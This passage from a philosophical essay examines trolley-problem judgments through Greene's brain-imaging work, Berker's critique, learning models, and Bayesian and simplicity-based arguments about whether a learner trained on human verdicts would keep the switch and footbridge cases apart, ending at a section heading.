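Greene and four colleagues published the main brain-imaging study of such judgments in 2001. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes the study's design and challenges the moral conclusions that Greene and Singer drew from it. In each of two experiments, nine people read dilemmas in a functional magnetic resonance imaging scanner, which tracks oxygenated blood as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. Each participant read a set of "personal" moral dilemmas (14 in the first experiment, 22 in the second), 19 "impersonal" ones and 20 with no moral content, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. They had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and press a button to say whether the proposed act was appropriate.

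The researchers called a dilemma personal if the act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. By this definition, the footbridge case is personal and the switch case is impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, areas that people also use for abstract reasoning and problem solving.

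The study also appeared to show that people who approved of personal harm had to overcome an emotional reaction first. They took 6.8 seconds on average to answer, while those who disapproved took 5.0. Singer relied on this result, but Berker shows that it came from an error in the analysis. The personal dilemmas included some easy ones, such as whether an architect may push an unpleasant boss off a building, to which nearly everyone quickly said no.

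For example, suppose 20 people judge one hard case and one easy case. In the hard case, ten approve and ten disapprove, and all of them take 7 seconds. In the easy case, all 20 disapprove after 4 seconds. The average time is then 7 seconds for approval and (10 × 7 + 20 × 4) / 30 = 5 seconds for disapproval, even though the two answers took equally long in the only case where people disagreed. When Greene and colleagues later removed the easy cases, they found no reliable difference in response time.

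The scans are hard to interpret as evidence about the two trolley cases. The study included the case of the trolley driver, not that of the bystander at the switch, and Foot would say that the driver kills someone whatever he does. The personal dilemmas were also a mixed group. Two other researchers asked five professional philosophers to classify them. For fewer than half of the dilemmas, a majority said that the choice was between a deontological and a consequentialist option. In a larger follow-up study, activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the areas associated with emotion, predicted *approval* of acts like the push.

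Berker also lists studies that go beyond correlation. In one, people who had just watched a comedy sketch were more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had watched a dull documentary, but the sketch had no comparable effect on judgments about the driver case. In another, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, approved of personal harms more often than other people did. So emotion probably contributes to the judgment against pushing.

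This claim is weaker than the dual-process theory, which many cognitive scientists have rejected on empirical grounds, as Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. It also doesn't show that the judgment is mistaken, because an emotion can be a response to something that matters. Many patients with the same kind of brain damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so a weaker emotional response is hardly a sign of better judgment.

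### Berker's objection

Berker's main objection is that neuroscience contributes nothing to the debunking argument. The premise that force is morally irrelevant is a moral judgment, which no brain scan could confirm. The argument would be just as strong if the harsh response to force turned out to be unemotional. It doesn't need the evolutionary story either. Berker thinks that if an evolutionary origin alone counted against a judgment, too much would be undermined, because our preference for saving more lives and our ability to do mathematics presumably have evolutionary origins too.

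Berker grants that neuroscience could provide hints. If the brain area that responds to the footbridge case were known to distinguish intentional from unintentional actions, we might check whether intention explains the verdict. But once we had identified the feature that explains the verdict, we would still have to decide whether it mattered morally.

His opponents concede much of this. Singer wrote that Greene's data "cannot prove any normative view right or wrong" without a moral argument to connect them. In an unfinished reply, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) says that research on personal force bears more directly on moral questions than brain scans do. That research supports the first premise, but the second rests on a moral judgment. Together they can still teach us something, because a person may be sure that force is irrelevant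 without realising how much it affects their own verdicts.

Berker even accepts the second premise in its simplest form. He thinks no reasonable philosopher would claim that it matters in itself whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. But he doubts that such a crude distinction explains deontological judgments. He notes that the force experiments did not test what people think of an agent who threatens the man with a knife to make him jump, or tricks him into stepping backwards. If people condemned those acts as strongly as the push, they might be objecting to coercion or assault, which would be much harder to call morally irrelevant.

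The 45-country replication is strong evidence that personal force has some effect, but it did not include these cases either. Railton's Beckon case comes closest. The agent lures the man to his death without touching him, and people tended to disapprove, but the later finding of a confound makes this weak evidence. The first premise is therefore probably true of the difference between the push and the trapdoor. It is less certain that force explains why people object to pushing at all.

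Berker also argues that a defender of deontology can make the same kind of accusation. The process that favours saving the five may ignore something morally relevant, such as the separateness of persons. The survival of five other people does not compensate the man who dies. A debunker who replies that only the number of deaths matters is assuming what the argument was meant to prove. But one can call muscular force irrelevant without holding that only numbers matter, so the argument for discounting the effect of force is more secure than Singer's argument that we should push.

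### What experience teaches about violence

In 2014 Railton, who devised the Beckon case, defended moral intuitions as the products of sophisticated learning. Greene summarises and answers his defence in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017). Railton's main example is a defence lawyer who has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She cannot fully explain the feeling, but she abandons her usual detached style, speaks from conviction and wins. Her intuition draws on years of experience with juries. Moral intuitions could be reliable for the same reason, even when people cannot give good arguments for them.

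Greene agrees that intuitions can be learned and intelligent, but he sets two conditions for trusting them. The learner must have seen a representative sample of cases, and the feedback must match the values it is supposed to serve. Whether a sample is representative depends on where the learner will use what it has learned. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly when ice fishing in Manitoba.

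Greene makes the problem more precise with a distinction from computer science. A model-free learner attaches a value *Q(a)* directly to an action *a* in a given situation. In a simple version, it receives a reward *r* after each action and updates the value by

*Q(a)* ← *Q(a)* + *α*[*r* − *Q(a)*],

where the learning rate *α* is between 0 and 1. The learner keeps no record of why the action was rewarded. A model-based learner does. It estimates the probability *P(o|a)* that the action will have each outcome *o*, assigns each outcome a value *U(o)*, and calculates

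*Q(a)* = Σ *P(o|a)U(o)*,

with the sum taken over all the outcomes. This takes more computation and gives more opportunities for error, but the learner can respond at once when it finds out that an outcome or its value has changed.

A well-known experiment with rats shows the difference. Researchers keep a rat hungry while it learns to press a lever for food. They then take the rat away from the lever, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, although it no longer wants the food. Suppose pressing had reached a value of 10 during training and food is now worth 0. A model-based rat would immediately calculate that pressing is worth 0, while a model-free rat with *α* = 0.1 would still value it at 10. The model-free rat's value would fall to 9 after one unrewarding press and to about 3.5 after ten.

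Greene thinks that we learn to recoil from violence in a similar way. Pushing and hitting people usually hurts them, distresses others and brings punishment, so we come to find such acts aversive in themselves. He cites research showing that people dislike firing a fake gun at someone as evidence that a kind of act can acquire this value apart from its results. The aversion is useful in everyday life. But in the footbridge case, killing someone violently is stipulated to have the best possible result. That changes *P(o|a)*, which isn't used to compute the model-free value, so we still feel horror at the push even if we overrule it.

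A learner trained on human verdicts could pick up the same error from the people who gave them. Greene concludes that we can use trolley cases to study how people think but should not treat our reactions to them as moral evidence.

*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) had already argued that cognitive science favours certain forms of consequentialism, partly on the grounds that we should rely more on conscious reasoning and less on automatic responses when we face unfamiliar problems. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) argues that we should abandon this notion of unfamiliarity. It is certainly hard to apply here, since almost everyone has seen someone being shoved but few have seen anyone stop a trolley with a body. The later argument is better because it identifies the connection that the footbridge case breaks, between violence and bad results.

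The comparison with the rat is still imperfect. By its own standards, the rat has nothing left to gain from pressing the lever. On the footbridge, the push still terrifies and kills an innocent man, which is much of what made violence bad. The unusual feature is that it also benefits five other people. A model-based learner would take that benefit into account, but it would approve of the push only if its values allowed the benefit to outweigh the harm. If *U(o)* assigns a large negative value to using someone against his will, a learner that plans carefully can refuse to push. Greene holds that applying model-based thinking to the first principles of morality results in consequentialism. But the formula doesn't specify which features of an outcome have value, or whether these include how it came about.

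The learning account also raises doubts about our approval of the switch. Few people have experience of killing someone with railway equipment, so they have had little chance to learn an aversion to it. Greene adds that the mechanism behind our aversion to violence does not respond to harmful side effects, which would explain why the death on the side track disturbs us less. Our response to the push may therefore be exaggerated, but our response to the switch may also be too weak, because we fail to react to a man's death when it is not part of the plan. Greene would reply that approval of the switch rests on explicit reasoning about the number of deaths. But that reasoning shows only that five deaths are worse than one. It does not show that we may kill one person to prevent the five deaths, and Thomson changed her mind about whether we may.

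### Why people trust those who refuse to push

We learn partly from other people's reactions. In 2016 Everett, Pizarro and Crockett published evidence that people trust those who refuse to push more than those who would. This fits Railton's survey, in which most people said they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed the man or beckoned him to his death. If that result is sound, people distrust a willingness to use someone's death, whether or not it involves physical force.

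We have good reason to value an aversion to violence as part of a person's character. We can rarely check another person's claim that hurting someone will do more good than harm, and such claims are often wrong or self-serving. A friend who finds violence repugnant is safer than one who will use it whenever it seems likely to save more lives.

It is a much weaker reason to think that the push would be wrong in the case as described, where the five really will be saved. Singer follows the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick in separating the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising it. We might decide not to praise people who are capable of pushing a stranger off a bridge, for fear that they will do it again when it saves nobody, and still think they acted rightly this time.

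The benefits of being trusted could count against the verdict. If people condemn pushing partly to appear reliable, they would have that motive whether or not pushing was wrong. Greene raises the possibility that people distort their moral judgments to advertise themselves as good partners, and that this can destroy more value than it creates. The bystander on the footbridge would keep a good reputation while five people died. The finding about trust also doesn't show that people who refuse to push are actually more trustworthy. If they are, their aversion benefits the people around them as well as themselves.

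The evidence about trust therefore supports the disposition against pushing more than it supports the verdict that pushing is wrong. A learner might conclude that pushing would be permissible if the facts were exactly as the story says, and still refuse to use violence in practice, because it could hardly ever be so sure of the facts and because people need to be able to rely on it. Consequentialists can accept this combination. Greene himself thinks it is probably best to make most moral decisions by relying on good habits.

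### Discounting only the part that comes from force

Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it applies only to the part of the asymmetry that personal force produces. Across the 2006 stories, about half of the drop in ratings from acts like the switch to acts like the push came from using a death as a means, without any force. In the sequence of boxcar stories, the share was about a third. These fractions depend on the stories, but in both cases personal force does not explain the whole drop.

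A learner could make this correction by replacing people's verdict on the push with their verdict on the trapdoor, where the agent also uses the man's death but does not push him. In the scoring used earlier, let *F* be the additional weight that people give to personal force. The scores are then:

- switch: *B − K*
- push, as people judge it: *B − K − M − F*
- push, without the effect of force: *B − K − M*

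Removing *F* changes the verdict on the push only if *B* is greater than *K + M* and at most *K + M + F*. If *B* is between *K* and *K + M*, the objection to using the man is enough to forbid the push, and the learner should keep the two verdicts apart. If *K* is greater than *B*, both acts remain forbidden.

The interaction between the two features complicates the correction. Force lowered the ratings only when the death was a means, so it may work by making people more aware that the agent is using someone. They could miss this when the agent uses a lever. If so, their response to the push would be the better guide to the weight of *M*, and the learner should judge the trapdoor more harshly instead of judging the push more leniently. The participant who felt fooled by the line-pulling made a correction of this kind. We can't tell from the ratings which correction is right, because both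 make the push and the trapdoor equal.

Greene is also suspicious of the remainder. He suggests that our sensitivity to the difference between means and side effects may reflect "the limitations of our cognitive architecture rather than a deep moral truth". If our aversion to harm doesn't respond to side effects, people would draw this distinction whether or not it mattered morally, which is a good reason not to treat its popularity as strong evidence for it.

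Unlike personal force, however, the distinction has an independent argument for it. Quinn held that people are not available for others to use, and that claim doesn't depend on how many people feel worse about the trapdoor than the switch. A critic could answer that it appeals to us only because we already have the intuition, but would then need to explain why the same suspicion doesn't extend to other appealing moral principles, including the principle that we should save the greater number.

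A learner that accepts both the debunking of force and Quinn's argument should keep a smaller objection to the push than most people have. It should apply the same objection to the trapdoor case, and to the loop case if the bystander there is also using the man. Whether the objection still forbids the push depends on how much weight *M* deserves compared with saving four more lives, and the learner cannot determine that from the strength of people's horror at pushing.

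## Working out what a preference for simplicity does to the two verdicts

A learner that prefers simple rules will usually keep the two verdicts apart when it has a realistic amount of data, even though one rule for both cases is shorter than two. The standard ways of penalising complexity also reward accurate prediction, and as judgments accumulate, the reward grows much faster than the penalty.

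### Trading fit against complexity

Suppose a learner is comparing a simple model of people's judgments with a more complex one. By Bayes' theorem,

P(complex | data) / P(simple | data) = [P(complex) / P(simple)] × [P(data | complex) / P(data | simple)].

The left side is the odds on the complex model after the learner has seen the data. The learner calculates them by multiplying the prior odds, which express how plausible the complex model was beforehand, by a ratio that compares how well the two models predicted the data. A learner can favour simplicity by starting with low prior odds on complex models. Even without low prior odds, a complex model is at a disadvantage because it divides its probability among all the patterns it could fit, which leaves less for the pattern that occurred.

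We can also describe this trade in terms of length. With an efficient code, it takes −log₂ *p* bits to record something that had probability *p*, so a model that predicts the judgments well allows a shorter record of them. The learner chooses the model with the smallest total of

length of the model + length of the data, given the model.

An extra clause is worth adding if it shortens the record of the data by more than it lengthens the model. This rule agrees with Bayes' theorem if a model that takes *L* bits to state has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*L*). Natural logarithms give lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

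Some models contain parameters that the learner has to estimate, such as an approval rate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ½ ln *N* nats for each parameter, where *N* is the number of judgments. Roughly, this is because *N* judgments determine a rate only to within about 1/√*N*, so the learner must pick one of about √*N* distinguishable values, which takes ln √*N* = ½ ln *N* nats. The BIC is an approximation for large samples.

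### One approval rate or two

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the average approval rates from the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues, 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. A learner that collects *n* judgments of each case can describe them with one shared rate of 66% or with a separate rate for each case.

If people approve at rate *a* and the model uses rate *q*, recording one judgment takes on average

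−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*) nats.

A pair of judgments, one on each case, takes 1.282 nats with the shared rate and 1.179 with separate rates, a saving of about 0.103 nats per pair. But separate rates require one more parameter, which adds ½ ln(2*n*) nats because there are 2*n* judgments.

| Judgments per case | Saving from separate rates (nats) | Cost of the extra parameter (nats) |
|---|---|---|
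| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 3.8 |

After about 18 judgments per case, the better fit from separate approval rates outweighs the penalty for the extra parameter. With 1,000 per case, the evidence for separate rates is overwhelming. The approval rates of 89% and 11% in the 2007 survey by Hauser and colleagues would justify separate rates after even fewer judgments, since separate rates would save 0.69 nats per pair of judgments.

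A smaller difference takes more judgments to learn. With 72% approval for the loop, separate rates for the switch and the loop save only 0.011 nats per pair, so the learner needs about 280 judgments of each. The 42-country survey included countries with as few as 200 participants. With 200 judgments per case at the average rates, a learner would distinguish the footbridge from the switch but merge the switch with the loop. Ordinary significance tests can also miss small differences when samples are small. Awad and colleagues report that an earlier project found significantly more support for the switch than the loop in 11 of 19 countries, and that the other eight mostly had smaller samples.

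The calculation treats all the judgments as independent, but every participant in the 42-country survey judged all three cases, in random order. People who approve of one sacrifice are probably more likely to approve of another, so a learner that compared each person's own answers should detect the difference with even less data.

### When the labels keep only the majority

Many training sets record one verdict per case rather than the share of people who gave it. In the 42-country averages, a majority approves of both acts, though only 51% approve in the footbridge case. Both cases would get the label "permissible", which removes the difference in approval before the learner sees it, so the learner would merge them even if it had no preference for simplicity.

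Chance also affects this outcome. If 51% of a population approves of pushing, a random panel of 101 people will have a majority against it about 42% of the time. In the 2007 survey, the majority verdicts differed between the two cases, so majority labels would preserve the difference but exaggerate it, turning 89% and 11% approval into a plain yes and a plain no.

The way we score a learner can have a similar effect. Suppose we count only how often it predicts an individual's answer correctly. If it always predicts approval, it will be right on about 81% of the switch judgments and 51% of the footbridge judgments. Knowing the separate rates would not improve this score, because approval is the best guess in both cases. To learn the difference, it needs a score that depends on the probabilities it assigns, like the one in the calculation above.

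### A principle or a list of exceptions

Suppose a learner's basic rule is to act whenever more people will live as a result. To keep the two verdicts apart, it could add an exception for the footbridge, another for pushing with a pole, and another for the surgeon who would cut up a visitor. Or it could add the general principle that one may not use a person's death as a means.

Suppose the principle takes 20 bits to state and each exception takes 6. A list of three exceptions is shorter than the principle, at 18 bits, but a fourth brings the list to 24, so the principle is shorter from then on. Unlike the list, the principle also applies to cases the learner has not seen.

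The principle will sometimes get people's verdicts wrong. For example, it forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, though most people in the 42-country survey would turn it. If the learner has to correct each such mistake with a 6-bit exception, adding the 20-bit principle reduces the total number of bits only if it replaces at least four more exceptions than it creates. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour a moral distinction that accounts for enough cases.

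These lengths depend on the concepts a learner starts with. "Using someone" is a short phrase in English but would need a long definition in a language that could describe only positions and speeds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the choice of language changes the complexity of every description by at most a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large. A useful distinction will be worth stating in any language that can express it if the learner has seen enough cases, but if it has seen only a few, its starting concepts may determine whether it adopts the distinction.

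### What the judgments cannot settle

So far, the learner has only been predicting what people will say. Whether they are right is a different question, and more judgments of the same kind can't answer it. Compare two hypotheses:

- **Moral difference.** Using someone's death as a means counts against an act by the amount *M*, and people's judgments reflect this correctly.
- **Bias.** Using someone's death as a means does not matter, but it makes people's judgments harsher by the same amount.

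Both hypotheses predict the same judgments in every case, so the ratio of their likelihoods is always 1. A learner that starts with odds of three to one in favour of a moral difference will still have those odds after a million judgments. A preference for simplicity doesn't favour either hypothesis, because both need one extra parameter, whether to describe morality or to describe the teachers.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. They represent a person by a reward function *R*, which describes what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases. The learner observes only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Even if the learner could predict that behaviour perfectly, every reward function would remain possible, because each one produces the same behaviour when paired with some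 planner.

They then ask whether a preference for simplicity would solve the problem, and argue that it would not. Several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just lists what the person does.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner always chooses the most rewarding action.
- The person values *not* doing what they do, and the planner always chooses the least rewarding action.

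A reasonable account of someone's values and biases is likely to be more complex than these. It also has an opposite of about the same complexity, which reverses both the values and the planner. In the trolley cases, the opposite account would be that people think pushing is right and switching is wrong, but always report the reverse of what they think.

The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language. It also concerns actions rather than stated moral verdicts. But we can compare the hypothesis of a moral difference with the hypothesis of a bias without using this argument or the general theorem, because the two hypotheses are defined to predict the same judgments.

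Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's values or planning that it cannot derive from observation. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many such assumptions. One might be that people's considered judgments are better than their first reactions. If people notice that force influenced them and then decide it is irrelevant, a learner with this assumption could count that as evidence of bias.

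A learner makes a normative assumption even if nobody states one. Many methods assume that people's choices reflect their values, apart from random mistakes. Under that assumption, any stable difference between the switch and footbridge verdicts must reflect a difference in values, so the learner keeps them apart. A learner that assumes people are systematically biased might merge the verdicts, given the same data.

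Experiments can help identify some kinds of bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who reason correctly from distorted experience, for instance because they give too little weight to bad outcomes. If the distortion is fixed, an observer may never be able to distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one in a different environment. If it depends on the user's beliefs, the observer can identify it by intervening. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that people reject the push because they doubt it would work could change that belief and see whether their verdicts change. This wouldn't work for an aversion that stayed the same whatever people believed.

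*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes correcting for bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices or ratings. It reports that the correction helps even when the method for detecting bias is imperfect. It also warns of paternalism, because a language model would decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback. The risk is greater in the trolley cases because there is no agreed answer to check the correction against.

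### When the verdicts do merge

Apart from a simple shortage of data, four conditions can make a learner merge the two verdicts:

| Condition | Why the verdicts merge | Would more judgments separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's description of a case leaves out the relevant feature | Both cases appear as "one dies, five live" | No, because identical inputs get identical outputs |
| The prior gives no probability to separate verdicts | Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero | No |
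| The labels combine different answers or different cases | The difference is missing from the training data | Not unless someone restores the separate answers |
| The learner assumes that the difference is the teachers' error | It corrects the verdicts until they agree | No, because it treats the additional judgments as further errors |

A learner that thinks separate verdicts unlikely can still adopt them given enough evidence. Suppose its prior odds on separate rates are one to a million. That amounts to an additional penalty of 13.8 nats, which about 160 judgments per case would outweigh. However, some training methods add a fixed complexity penalty to the average error. Separate rates reduce the average error by about 0.05 nats per judgment, so if the penalty is larger than that, the learner will never separate the cases, however many judgments it sees.

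Whether the merged verdict permits or forbids both acts can also depend on which examples the learner happens to see. Suppose a learner can't distinguish the cases, and permits an act if more than half of the combined judgments approve of it. With the approval rates from the 2007 survey, it will permit both acts if most of its examples are switch cases and forbid both if most are footbridge cases. With the 42-country averages, it will permit both whatever the mixture, because both rates are above 50%.

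### Distrusting intuitions and avoiding overfitting

A more principled argument for simple rules starts from the assumption that our intuitions contain errors. Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, compares moral theorising to drawing a curve through data points. If we distrust the points in some region, we give them less weight and let the curve run more smoothly through it. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer. Hanson thinks this "might, but need not" lead us all the way to a principle as simple as utilitarianism.

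How strongly a preference for simplicity favors merging the two verdicts depends on the kind of error we expect in the judgments. Suppose the learner gives each judgment of the push only a tenth of the weight of a judgment of the switch. Separate rates then save about 0.02 nats per pair instead of 0.103, so the learner needs more than a hundred judgments per case, instead of 18, before it separates the verdicts. This distrust delays the separation but does not prevent it. To reject a stable difference, the learner must think that the judgments of the push are wrong in a consistent direction, which is what a debunking argument is meant to show.

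Powers raises a related concern in *Moral Overfitting*, which describes much of ethics as building models that take the facts of a case and predict whether an act is right. A model overfits when it matches the errors and accidents in its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. When a model gives an unwelcome answer, philosophers often add a clause to correct it, and few ask whether the new clause overfits.

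Powers gives the example of Kant, who objected to treating people merely as means but also accepted the authority of husbands over wives. One could reconcile the two by adding to the model a clause about the superiority of husbands. The new model would fit what Kant's contemporaries thought about marriage, but it would also predict that many other inequalities between men and women are acceptable. With a more rigid model, one could have seen that the judgments about marriage were the problem.

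Powers, whose main example from current philosophy is the trolley problem literature, recommends fitting moral models mainly to cases that a simple rule can generate. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the switch and the footbridge cases. It is less clear that it generates Kamm's cases with an additional tractor, so we might leave those out instead of adding a clause for them.

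This is a reasonable criticism of the most elaborate principles, but it does not support merging the two verdicts. Powers explicitly keeps the footbridge case among those a model should get right. Powers also doesn't provide a way to tell when a rule for generating cases is simple enough, which the proposal needs. Someone could reply that the tractor cases are also about harming one person to save many.

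Powers also doesn't think that simplicity should outweigh other virtues. We may use it "merely as a tiebreaker" between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. A more complex model might explain more or cover more cases, and we don't know how to weigh those advantages against its complexity. *What is overfitting?*, a short abstract on machine learning, treats simplicity as a stand-in for how well the evidence supports a model, and so also recommends the simpler model only when everything else is equal, which the modeller still has to judge.

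The usual remedy for overfitting is to set some data aside and test the model on them. We can test a model of human verdicts this way by checking whether it predicts people's answers to new cases. A model of what is right is harder to test because, as Powers observes, we can look at the sky to check a weather forecast, but we have no comparable way to check whether someone should turn a trolley. A distinction that holds up in predicting people's answers to new cases is not an accident of the sample, but it could still be a moral mistake that many people share.

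### How rational learners arrive at narrow rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that a rational learner can favour narrow rules from the start, rather than beginning with a broad rule, such as minimising harm, and adding restrictions only reluctantly. They rely on the size principle, by which the narrowest of several nested hypotheses that are all consistent with the examples is the most probable, other things being equal.

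May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) explains the principle with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below six each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But each particular number has a probability of 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/10 on a ten-sided one, so the sequence is about 460 times as probable on the six-sided die, or (10/6)¹².

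Nichols applies the same reasoning to moral rules. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. Suppose a rule forbids causing any foreseen harm, and half of its violations involve intended harm. If a child hears about five violations chosen at random, the chance that all five involve intended harm is 1 in 32. If the rule forbids only intended harm, all five are certain to involve it. Five such examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 32 to 1. A child who learned that rule, and who assumed that acts are permissible unless a rule forbids them, would reject the push and accept the switch.

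Nichols explains the distinction between doing and allowing in the same way. Adults mostly tell children what not to do, and rarely tell them not to let things happen. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) cites an earlier finding that, from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, people inferred a rule against causing it but not against allowing it. In the paper's own experiments, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing it. So people's preference for rules about acts may come from the other rules they have learned. A learner trained mostly on rules about outcomes would presumably need more evidence before it distinguished doing from allowing.

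People may not follow the size principle exactly. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of members of one of two invented groups breaking an unfamiliar rule. Adults and children aged seven or eight used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule applied to both groups, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to both whatever the evidence. Overall, adults and children chose the wider rule more often than an unbiased Bayesian model would. The study tested judgments about who has to follow a rule, not about means and side effects, but it suggests that people sometimes lean towards broad rules.

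If Nichols is right, people may draw the usual moral distinctions because they reasoned well from the examples they had, not because emotion overcame them. That would weaken a debunking argument that treats these distinctions as emotional reflexes. It would not show that the distinctions are correct, mainly because, as May points out, the evidence consists mostly of what parents and society call violations, which may be a poor guide to ethics. By the same principle, a child could rationally learn that only men may vote.

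The calculation also assumes that the examples are a random sample of violations. If adults scold children only for intended harms because those are easier to notice, a child would hear the same five examples under either rule, so the examples would no longer favour the narrow rule. This resembles Greene's concern that our experience of violence is a poor guide to unusual cases. May adds that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a full theory must also explain how people learn wider rules.

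### Whether simplicity is evidence of moral truth

The size principle concerns which rule best explains a set of examples. A critic who would overrule people's verdicts for the sake of a simpler theory must also claim that simple moral theories are more likely to be true. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural defence of this claim presupposes moral realism. Zhao uses the term broadly, for any view on which moral claims can be true in a substantial sense, even if their truth depends on human minds.

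The defence is another application of Bayes' theorem. Suppose we are confident that it is wrong to injure people, to break promises, and so on for *n* kinds of act. On a pluralist theory, these duties are independent, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, only one of which matches what we believe. On a unified theory, a single feature makes all wrong acts wrong, so if it could be any of *m* features, there are only *m* possibilities. With *n* = 10 and *m* = 20, and every possibility equally likely, the unified theory gives our beliefs a probability of 1/20 and the pluralist theory gives them 1/1,024. The evidence then favours the unified theory by about 51 to 1.

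Those odds depend on the duties being independent, which a pluralist need not accept, and on the unified theory agreeing with our judgments. If the theory conflicts with some of them, we must consider how likely those judgments are to be false and how plausible we found simple theories to begin with. Zhao uses these two factors to explain a disagreement among realists. W. D. Ross, who trusted ordinary moral judgments, accepted several basic duties, while Michael Huemer, who thinks many intuitions are unreliable, is more willing to revise them.

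If there are no moral facts in this sense, simplicity can't make a theory more likely to match them. Zhao considers other reasons to value simplicity and finds them weak. A simple theory is not necessarily easier to use, since calculating all the consequences of an act can be much harder than making an ordinary judgment. Some philosophers just like simple theories, but Zhao thinks it would be wrongfully self-assertive to use that taste to condemn people who don't share it for refusing to kill one person to save five. Without realism, simplicity might only break ties between theories that fit our judgments equally well.

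Kagan offers a moral reason to prefer simple theories. He objects to "dangling distinctions", which we treat as important although we can't explain why they matter by appeal to a more general distinction. A rule about skin colour might match a slaveholder's intuitions, but that would not justify the rule. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing and allowing also dangles, and that we should drop it.

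Zhao replies that most people still accept some dangling distinctions after reflection, including the one between doing and allowing. We may also be more certain that drowning someone is worse than letting them drown than we are that every distinction needs a deeper explanation. And explanations have to end somewhere. Kagan's own theory ends with an unexplained distinction between producing the best outcome and failing to do so. These replies show that a distinction can be true without a deeper explanation, but as the slaveholder's example makes clear, that doesn't mean we should trust every distinction we can't explain.

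None of this affects a learner that uses simplicity only to predict what people will say. Whether or not there are moral facts, the learner can check its predictions against what people say. The metaethical question arises when someone treats the learner's simpler rule as a reason to think that people are wrong.

### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is supposed to balance simplicity against our existing judgments, but most descriptions of it don't specify how much each should count. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn the method into a computer model. They explain its parts with trolley cases, although their simulations use abstract sentences. An agent has a set of commitments, such as "it is impermissible to push the man", and a theory made up of principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory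 by

*Z* = *α*_A × account + *α*_S × systematicity + *α*_F × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications. Faithfulness measures how far the agent has kept its initial commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent alternates between choosing the best theory for its commitments and the best commitments for its theory, until neither changes.

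In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. If account stays the same, a gain of 0.1 in systematicity offsets a loss of up to 0.55 in faithfulness, so an agent with these weights will readily give up an initial judgment that doesn't fit its theory. Beisbart and colleagues say that the same results hold for a range of similar weights, but that the method becomes more conservative as faithfulness counts for more. So we can't say whether reflective equilibrium would preserve the verdict on the push until we choose the weights, and the model doesn't determine them.

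One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples resembles the choice between permitting both acts and forbidding both. The agent starts with five commitments. One principle supports three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival, incompatible principle does the same for a different set of three. The agent ends up with one of the principles and gives up two of its original commitments. Both outcomes have the same score, and random choices determine which one it reaches. When Beisbart and colleagues reverse a single initial commitment, the tie disappears and one principle wins. Chance or a single additional judgment could similarly determine whether a learner that merges the trolley verdicts permits both acts or forbids both.

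Agents that use the same method may also end up with very different views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, and found that it was surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

The model by Beisbart and colleagues makes two simplifications that matter for the trolley cases. First, it counts all commitments equally, so an agent that is much surer about the push than about the switch can't give its verdict on the push more weight, although the model could be extended with weights for individual commitments. Second, it measures simplicity by the number of principles, regardless of how complicated each one is, so "you may turn trolleys but not push people" counts as one principle, just like "save the greatest number". Beisbart and colleagues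 suggest leaving complicated principles out of the set from which the agent chooses. But then whoever sets up the model decides in advance which distinctions are too complicated, and can rule out separate verdicts before the agent has compared any theory with its judgments.

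## Observing what pressure for consistency does to people

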